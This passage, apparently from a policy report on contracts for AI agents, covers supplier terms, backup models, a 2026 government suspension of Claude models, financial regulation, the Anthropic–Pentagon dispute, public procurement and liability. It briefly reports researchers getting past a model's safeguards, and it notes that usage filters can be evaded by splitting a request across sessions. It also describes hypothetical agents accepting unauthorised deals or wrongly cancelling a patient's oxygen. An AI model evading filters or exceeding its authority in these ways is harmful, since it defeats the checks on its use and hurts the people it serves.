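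The Cyber Risk Institute has proposed that financial firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data sources behind each use of AI. If someone finds a fault in a shared model, a firm with such a list can quickly see which of its systems are exposed. A regulator that combined the lists could see how much of a sector depends on one model. In October 2025 the FSB suggested indicators that authorities could use to measure this dependence, including market concentration and how easily firms could switch providers.

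Flow-down terms address a gap between contracts. If the agent supplier promises to report any model fault to the manufacturer within 24 hours of hearing about it, but the model provider has 72 hours to tell the supplier, the manufacturer may wait 96 hours. If the model provider's terms don't require it to report faults, the manufacturer may never hear about them. A small supplier can impose a shorter deadline on the company that scans its invoices, but probably not on a large model provider. The supplier can still show the manufacturer which duties it has passed on and which it hasn't. The manufacturer could also sign up for public alerts about the model provider's service.

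Regulators can supply the bargaining power that a single customer lacks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this encouraged suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. Model providers might also do so if enough regulated customers had to ask for the same terms.

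Sub-agents, or assistant agents, can add a supplier that nobody at the manufacturer has heard of. The payment agent might find a currency-conversion agent in an online marketplace and send it a vendor's bank details. The authority schedule already requires the manufacturer's consent for this. The supplier contract should also make the supplier responsible for a sub-agent's actions as if they were its own, require the sub-agent to keep the same logs, and bar it from bringing in further agents. The stop switch should also cut off the sub-agent's access. These restrictions will sometimes prevent the agent from finding a quicker way to do its job.

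The manufacturer's data export should include what a replacement agent would need: records of the 24,000 payments made each year, the approved vendor list, the approval triggers, the test cases and the corrections that clerks have made over time. Without the corrections, the new agent might repeat mistakes that the old one had stopped making. The manufacturer should try loading an export into another system once a year, because a file that only the old supplier's software can read is of little use.

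Suppliers have little reason to help a departing customer, so the parties should agree on the price of that help before they sign. At $200 an hour, 80 hours of assistance would cost $16,000. Mayer Brown recommends that the contract address the right to migrate when a third party materially changes its terms, prices, use of data, security or model performance. Without that right, the manufacturer might have to pay for the rest of a long contract after the model it relied on had changed.

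Three more months of service during a move would cost the manufacturer $30,000 at its usual rate. The supplier can provide this only while it has access to the model and enough money to operate. Some software customers protect themselves against a supplier's bankruptcy by having a neutral third party hold a copy of the supplier's code. To run an agent from that code, the manufacturer would also need its own agreement with the model provider and staff who could operate the agent.

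### Choosing a backup

Agents from different suppliers may run on the same model. If the manufacturer spends another $120,000 a year on a rival payment agent that uses the same model as its first, it is better protected against the first supplier's bankruptcy, but a fault in the model would still stop or mislead both agents.

| Backup | The agent supplier fails | One model fails or disappears | The model provider's whole service fails |
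|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier using the same model | Helps | No help | No help |
| The same model through another cloud platform | No help | No help | May help |
| An older model from the same provider | No help | Usually helps | No help |
| A model from another provider | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Clerks paying by hand | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The supplier could also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. No provider could then withdraw it remotely, but the supplier would have to pay for the servers and deal with security problems itself.

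A backup model needs regular testing because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. The supplier can compare the two models on past invoices, as it would for an update, but they will probably disagree more often than two versions of the same model. If they differ on 200 invoices, a clerk would need about 17 hours to check them, or 67 hours a year if the supplier repeats the test every three months. The backup also has to pass the authority schedule's test cases.

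The sector benefits less from backups if everyone chooses the same one. Suppose one model runs 60% of a sector's agents, a second runs 30% and a third runs 10%. If the first model fails and all its users switch to the second, the second has to handle three times its usual load. If it has capacity for only 50% more than usual, it could accept only a quarter of the agents switching to it. A company can pay a provider to reserve capacity, but it would rarely use that capacity, and the reservation could leave less for others in an emergency.

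### The loss of two models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not target.

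The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Customers had no warning of the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

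Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through other companies' cloud platforms may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore that access as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 had been available only to a small number of trusted partners. The government let a set of US organisations use it again from 26 June, after two weeks. Lagarde of the ECB called the episode an abrupt cut-off for Europe. According to The Brussels Times, she said access to one of the models was still limited to organisations vetted by the US administration after the general-use model had returned.

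Customers could not get around the suspension by using the same models through a partner platform. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* reports that the suspension also applied on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a customer that had tested its agent on one of them could switch back.

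No contract could have kept the suspended models running, because a promise to provide a service doesn't override a government order. Many contracts also excuse a company from performing when the law forbids it. A notice period, however, could have delayed a customer's dependence on those models. If the payment agent's supplier had owed the manufacturer 30 days' notice of a planned model change, and had given it on the day Fable 5 was released, the agent couldn't have switched to Fable 5 before 9 July. It would have kept paying invoices with the older model throughout the suspension.

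National Law Review warns that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model may be especially exposed. It advises them to check model names, routing and fallback settings, since a system can call a suspended model without its owner knowing. The manufacturer could require the agent supplier, which knows the settings, to make these checks and to list the affected functions within an hour of any suspension.

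For a customer that had already switched, the contract could have required the supplier to move the agent to a tested older model or, if it couldn't, refund part of the fee. Without a backup, the manufacturer's clerks would have had to process invoices by hand for 12 weekdays, about 100 hours of work. A refund of 19 days' fees, about $6,200, might cover the clerks' wages but not the harm to vendors who were paid late.

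Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had added to block the reported technique. The filter did so in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. A deployer should therefore retest its agent before returning to a restored model, and the contract should let the deployer stay on the backup until those tests are complete.

Using a second provider's newest model might not have helped either. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration approved those partners. Two providers' newest models can therefore become unavailable for related reasons even if they share no technical fault. An older model or one from another country is a better backup against this risk, although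 an older model may be less capable and a foreign one may bring its own political risks.

### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes some contract terms compulsory for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Article 30, every contract for technology services must cover:

- the services, and whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of them
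- where the supplier provides the services and keeps data, with advance notice of changes
- how the supplier protects data, and how the customer gets it back if the supplier fails or the contract ends
- service levels
- help during a technology incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand
- cooperation with regulators
- rights to end the contract, with notice periods
- the supplier's part in the customer's security training

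If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include additional terms. The supplier must accept precise performance targets, report developments that could affect its service, test its contingency plans and take part in simulated attacks. The customer and its regulator must have rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere.

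DORA doesn't apply to the manufacturer's contract because the manufacturer is not a financial firm, but Article 30 is a useful checklist. It predates widespread use of agents and contains no authority schedule or approval triggers. Its transition period also wouldn't have restored Fable 5 in June, because the provider had to stop immediately.

Figures on how many contracts contain all the required terms are hard to find. The FCA's experience with outsourcing suggests that such rules can change what suppliers offer, but that is only indirect evidence that Article 30 is working.

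DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. They have designated 19 suppliers so far. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including IBM, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group. None of the eight is a stand-alone model developer, though Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models.

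The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, its financial system. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* lists the first four, which are parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Regulators can demand information from designated suppliers and make rules for individual ones. The suppliers must assess themselves every year and test how they would cope with severe disruption, according to Reed and colleagues.

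Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, wrote in July that they expected major AI providers to be on the UK Treasury's list of critical third parties by the end of the year. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine companies now on the list is a stand-alone model developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

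The FSB has no power to impose contract terms or supervise suppliers. The last of the 12 practices in its June draft covers AI suppliers. Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, summarise it as a call for more thorough vendor checks, stronger contracts, monitoring and exit planning. They also describe two recurring problems in the draft's case studies, that banks have little information about a vendor's model and training data and that they are still legally accountable for what the AI does.

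| | EU | UK | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terms in supplier contracts | Article 30 of DORA lists them | The FCA's outsourcing rules require some | The June draft recommends stronger protections |
| Suppliers under direct oversight | 19 | Nine | None |

A regulator with direct oversight can ask a cloud company how many banks would stop working if one of its services failed. Contracts between individual companies can't address this shared dependence, because each bank knows only about itself. But Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough expertise to put this information together, and suggest that the law might require the large AI providers to do the analysis. They also expect some governments to object when another country regulates their companies.

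The UK's oversight is also narrow, covering only the services that matter to the whole financial system. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says that financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says the regulators' role is limited to the resilience of those services. A model that stays online but starts to misread invoices may therefore get less attention than one that goes offline. If either fault affected payment agents at 1,000 manufacturers, the financial regulators would have no direct power over the service those manufacturers had bought.

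## Contract limits in government and military use

Governments also buy AI agents, and they have powers over a supplier that the manufacturer lacks. A government can change the law that a contract refers to, keep its use of an agent secret and ban the supplier from other public work. Government use may also cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a missile strike on the wrong building, whereas the manufacturer can ask a stranger's bank to return $4,000.

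In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms limited what the customer could do with the model, unlike an authority schedule, which limits what an agent may do.

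### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

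In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

The department said publicly that it didn't intend to conduct mass surveillance or take people out of targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be mainly about how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the department's latest compromise included wording that would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

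On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

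President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

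### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the first, because the statute behind it covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The court also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It said the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

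The evidence didn't support the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before approving it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute requires no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US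 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The California court attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal to accept the contract term.

The two courts also seem to have given different weight to the same events. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court described a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that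 the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had since told the department that the company had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any contractor could now be designated for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review's article goes further, suggesting that a software company might qualify merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

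For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude elsewhere, but it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that support a defence contract only indirectly, such as accounting software. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

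### Who should decide what the military does with a model

According to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike a supplier's chief executive, a president can be voted out of office.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty during operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander whose system contains models from five suppliers might have to check five lists of restrictions. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, the proposal came close to giving Anthropic a veto, because commanders could not plan around its answer as they could around a fixed rule. Anthropic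 says that it has never believed it should be involved in operational decisions and that its limits concern broad areas of use.

Anthropic bases its case partly on what it knows about Claude's weaknesses and partly on gaps in the law. Amodei points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a picture of almost anyone's life, and an "all lawful uses" term might permit this. The department also writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful, including its own directive on autonomous weapons, so it could widen the permitted uses after signing without asking the supplier.

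Both arguments are good reasons for the two sides to part ways if they can't agree. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the move. It is harder to say what else a government may do to a company that refuses its terms. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The majority thought the department could reasonably prefer to stop using Claude entirely rather than slowly review every system that used it.

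### Limits based on reliability and limits based on principle

Anthropic's limit on weapons is mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the department improve that reliability. He objects to mass surveillance mainly on principle, since a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more intrusive. Reliability is a small part of that objection too, because Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

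A limit based on reliability should state what evidence would end it. Suppose the parties agreed to lift the weapons limit once tests showed that a system attacked the wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions. By the earlier rule for clean test results, showing this would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a wrongful attack. The parties would also have to agree on who ran the trials, and an enemy that changed its camouflage could soon make the results out of date, but they would at least be arguing about evidence. The supplier should have to share its own test results, so that it can't present a moral objection as a technical one.

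A limit based on principle stays in place however well the model performs in tests, so the customer needs to know its exact scope before building anything around the model. The term "mass surveillance" is too vague by itself, and the contract should say, for example, whether it covers a search of 1,000 people's purchased location records. The contract should also bar the supplier from adding new limits during its term without the customer's consent.

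### The terms OpenAI published

The day after the ban, OpenAI published extracts from its own deal for classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one of its kind, including Anthropic's. The comparison is less clear-cut, because OpenAI's agreement has looser wording in places but stronger technical controls.

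| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by a special usage policy | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
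| Technical control | None once the model is installed | Cloud only, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI says one of its red lines is no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. The department's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior officials' review of some designs, but it doesn't ban all autonomous weapons. A weapon that met those requirements might therefore comply with the clause without a person approving each attack.

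OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, saying that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam. But a drone with a steady connection could, in principle, send images to a model in the cloud and receive a target in return.

The parties improved the wording on surveillance on 2 March by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. This covers Amodei's example. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave it open to dispute whether the ban protects Americans whose data the department gathers while tracking foreigners. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

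OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. In the published extracts, only the weapons directive has a version date. Other parts refer to "applicable law", which could mean the law at the time of use. Naming the version of every rule would be safer for the supplier.

### Checking a limit on a classified system

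Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy technically or see how the department used Claude, so it had to rely on the department's promise to comply. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, which could have been evidence of how the department used it, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. A contract could let an inspector with security clearance review them every three months and tell the supplier only whether the department had crossed a limit. The department's inspector general could do this, though an outside inspector would be more independent.

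OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself, because it runs the filters and has engineers with clearance working alongside the government. This arrangement is stronger, but filters can check the content of a request more easily than its purpose. For example, an analyst could ask for summaries of ten purchased datasets in ten separate sessions and combine them afterwards. An engineer who noticed might also be barred from telling the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract, because they lack clearance.

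A rule that a person must approve each attack is also hard to check. The payment clerk who received 90 requests an hour had 40 seconds for each. An officer who approved targets at that pace would meet the wording of the rule but exercise very little judgement. The logs would need to record what the officer saw and how long each decision took.

Verification also conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A supplier that can update its filters remotely can better enforce a limit, but the government could treat that ability as a risk that the supplier will "manipulate" the product. Letting the department test each update before it goes live would reduce this problem. OpenAI might resist, since it says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards.

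### What a supplier can do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but it mentions no other remedy. Damages would probably be small, because a supplier loses little money when its customer spies on other people. The people under surveillance cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it.

Even terminating the contract may be difficult for a supplier. The standard disputes clause in US federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working until the dispute is resolved, and the courts that hear these disputes mostly award money instead of ordering the government to stop. The department also uses more flexible agreements, whose terms may differ. In Anthropic's case, a right to terminate wouldn't have turned off the models already running on the department's systems.

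A government can also retaliate on a scale few private customers can match. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its two-year agreement. It won relief there under constitutional and administrative law, which protected it better than its contract did.

A contract could still include steps short of termination. The supplier might first send a written question to a named official, who would have ten days to answer. If the answer didn't settle the matter, a reviewer with clearance could examine the records and suspend only the disputed use, so troops relying on the model for translation or logistics wouldn't lose it overnight. A determined government could ignore all of this, but officials who opposed the use would have a written procedure to invoke.

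### Standard terms for public buyers

Most public bodies want agents for ordinary work, such as sorting applications or paying suppliers. Three documents show what terms their contracts might include.

The EU's model clauses come from a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, both optional for buyers. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It binds the agencies, which pass its requirements on to suppliers through their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing schemes for the government, proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The clause would bind a supplier only if it were included in that supplier's contract.

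| | EU model clauses | US memorandum | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Binding on agencies | Proposed |
| Human oversight | The supplier designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | High-impact uses need human oversight and a way to intervene | The supplier supports human oversight and intervention |
| Logs | The system records events automatically | The agency must be able to monitor performance | The agency can trace how the system reached its output |
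| Changes | Some duties apply again after a substantial modification | Notice before the supplier adds new AI features | The supplier discloses which AI systems it uses |
| Permitted use | The intended purpose, which the contract describes | The agency's planned use, with limits on training models on government data | Any lawful government purpose |

The GSA draft would bring the Pentagon's position into civilian contracts. It would also bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This would be a considerable change, because US agencies have traditionally bought commercial software on the seller's standard licence where the licence complied with federal law and met their needs.

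The draft's ban on refusals could prohibit useful safeguards in AI agents. Suppose a federal agency buys the payment agent, which the supplier has set to hold a payment for a clerk's approval if the recipient's account details changed the day before. The agency might want that check, but the delay could count as a forbidden refusal under the draft. An exception for approval triggers and spending limits that the agency has accepted would solve this.

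A public buyer using the EU clauses should attach an authority schedule, because an intended purpose such as "paying supplier invoices" leaves open whether the agent may edit bank details or call on another agent. The buyer should also require the logs to include tool calls and approvals. It should require its consent for any new tool, since the supplier might not regard one as a substantial modification. The clauses don't cover liability or payment, so the buyer has to write those terms separately.

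The American memorandum handles new features better because it calls for advance notice of them. But it was written for AI purchases in general and sets no limits on what an agent may spend or change. An agency that relied on it alone could comply fully and still buy a payment agent with no hourly limit.

The EU clauses are based on the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the memorandum exempts national security systems. Hegseth's January order does cover the Pentagon's contracts, but it is broadly permissive. The 2023 weapons directive adds some limits, but it governs weapon systems and may not cover an agent that only ranks targets for an officer to approve.

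## Claims by outsiders and laws the contract cannot override

Unlike governments, private companies can't change the law that their contracts refer to. The manufacturer and the supplier of its AI agent can't decide between themselves whether a vendor may hold the manufacturer to a deal the agent made, whether an injured stranger may sue, or which public duties each of them owes.

### Deals an agent makes

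Suppose a vendor emails the payment agent, offering 3% off every invoice if the manufacturer commits to buying $600,000 of parts over the next year. The agent replies "accepted". The authority schedule forbids the agent from agreeing to new terms, but the vendor has never seen the schedule.

If a purchasing clerk had sent that reply, a court would apply agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The clerk had no permission from the manufacturer, and so no actual authority. The deal could still bind the manufacturer through apparent authority, which arises when a company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for it. Honouring the clerk's earlier, similar deals would be such conduct. The manufacturer could also ratify the deal, for instance by knowingly taking the discount.

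Software isn't an agent in the legal sense, so courts must apply these rules by analogy or find others. The UN's trade law commission has published one set, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which has legal force only in countries that enact it.

Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action by any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Both rules apply even if the outcome was unexpected. The agent's "accepted" would therefore count as the manufacturer's reply. Other law determines the consequences, and the manufacturer keeps any claim it has against the agent supplier.

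Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the vendor can't rely on the acceptance if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the vendor knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer didn't expect it. The manufacturer would probably fail the second condition, because an ordinary volume discount gives the vendor no reason to suspect that the acceptance was unexpected. It would have a stronger case if the agent had agreed to pay $400 each for parts that normally cost $4.

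Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. A majority of the judges held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, they examined what the software's programmer knew and intended. This worked because the software always gave the same output for the same input, whereas whoever sets up a payment agent has a much vaguer idea of what it will do.

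*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that gave information but made no booking or refund. It told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case supports holding a company responsible for what its software tells customers, but it doesn't establish that a company must honour every deal an agent makes.

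The manufacturer can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in its purchase contracts that only a named person's written confirmation can change the terms. A vendor that has signed such a clause can hardly claim it believed otherwise. The May draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard wording for businesses, though the European Law Institute had not approved it.

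### How far the comparison with a human agent goes

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when someone hands a task to an AI agent. The agent has discretion over how to do the job, may have information its user lacks, and may not serve the user's interests. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back or ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Employers and investors have long faced these questions with human agents, and their answers are a sensible starting point for an authority schedule.

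The comparison is much less helpful for controlling the agent. A company can pay a human broker commission, review the broker's work and sue over a breach of duty. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on software that makes decisions people can't interpret and operates at great speed and scale. The payment agent has no commission to lose and no money to pay damages. An outsider can often sue a human agent who falsely claims to have authority, but the vendor has no such claim against software.

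Under the Restatement, an agent must also consent to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and software can't consent. Reed and colleagues add that an AI agent bought from another company may take risks its user would not, and that the user may struggle to notice or correct this.

Some lawyers would instead compare the AI agent to a tool. Reed and colleagues point out that neither comparison makes the user responsible for everything, because liability for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks the user could foresee and what precautions the user took. This limit on the user's liability matters most when the AI agent injures somebody.

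### An oxygen delivery cancelled by mistake

A hypothetical home-care company delivers oxygen to patients in an EU country under a contract with the public health service. Its AI agent schedules the deliveries. A hospice emails to say that a patient called M. Keller no longer needs oxygen, and the agent cancels deliveries to a different M. Keller. Her cylinders run out on a Saturday night. She spends nine days in hospital and has lasting heart damage. Her care costs and lost earnings come to €30,000, and a court would award another €50,000 for pain and lasting injury.

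Keller has no contract with the home-care company, the agent supplier or the model provider. She can bring two main kinds of claim, one based on carelessness and one on an unsafe product.

**Negligence.** According to Lawfare, a claimant in American law usually has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, a sufficient causal link and an injury, each more likely than not. Details vary by state, and European countries have comparable fault-based claims. The home-care company plainly owed Keller a duty, since it knew that a missed delivery could kill her. Letting software stop a patient's oxygen based only on a name, without a patient number or a phone call, looks careless. Her case against the agent supplier is harder because she would have to show what its engineers should have done differently.

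Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars oppose holding developers and deployers liable for harm of this sort because they assume AI is uniquely disruptive. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, for the general-purpose models on which agents run, and observes that tort law will govern most serious risks of physical injury from these models because there is so little regulation in advance.

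In a **product liability** claim, Keller has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An agent placed on the market earlier falls under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that covers software.

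| | Negligence | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant proves | Carelessness caused the loss | A defect caused the loss |
| Who may claim | People and companies | People only |
| Who may have to pay | Anyone who owed a duty of care, including a deployer | The maker of the product or of a defective component, and sometimes an importer or seller |
| Losses that count | Injury and property damage; purely financial loss only in limited cases | Death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, except what people use only for work |

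The agent supplier is the maker, so Keller could claim against it even though the home-care company bought the agent. She would argue that people are entitled to expect software that manages oxygen to check a patient's identity before it cancels anything. The directive covers her €30,000 in financial losses because they result from an injury. Whether she receives money for pain depends on national law. The home-care company isn't a maker unless it substantially modified the agent. The model provider could be liable for a defective component, but a general-purpose model that occasionally confuses two names may not be defective, particularly if its documentation warns about this.

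Once Keller's claim looks plausible, a court can order the supplier to hand over relevant records, and if the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Keller shows that the defect or link is likely.

The small firm whose account the bank froze has a much weaker claim. The directive doesn't compensate it, because it isn't an individual and its loss is purely financial. A negligence claim may also fail, because many courts refuse to compensate outsiders for purely financial loss.

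### Why a contract can't remove her claim

Like the small firm, Keller isn't bound by a liability cap in a contract between other companies. Under the directive, a cap is ineffective even against an injured person who agreed to it. If the home-care company had made every patient accept the supplier's terms before the first delivery, a clause capping liability at €1,000 would still not reduce Keller's claim under the directive. Without this rule, software makers could use their standard terms to exclude liability under the directive, and patients who need oxygen could not realistically refuse those terms.

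National laws often contain similar prohibitions. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and allows it to exclude liability for other losses only if the exclusion is reasonable.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

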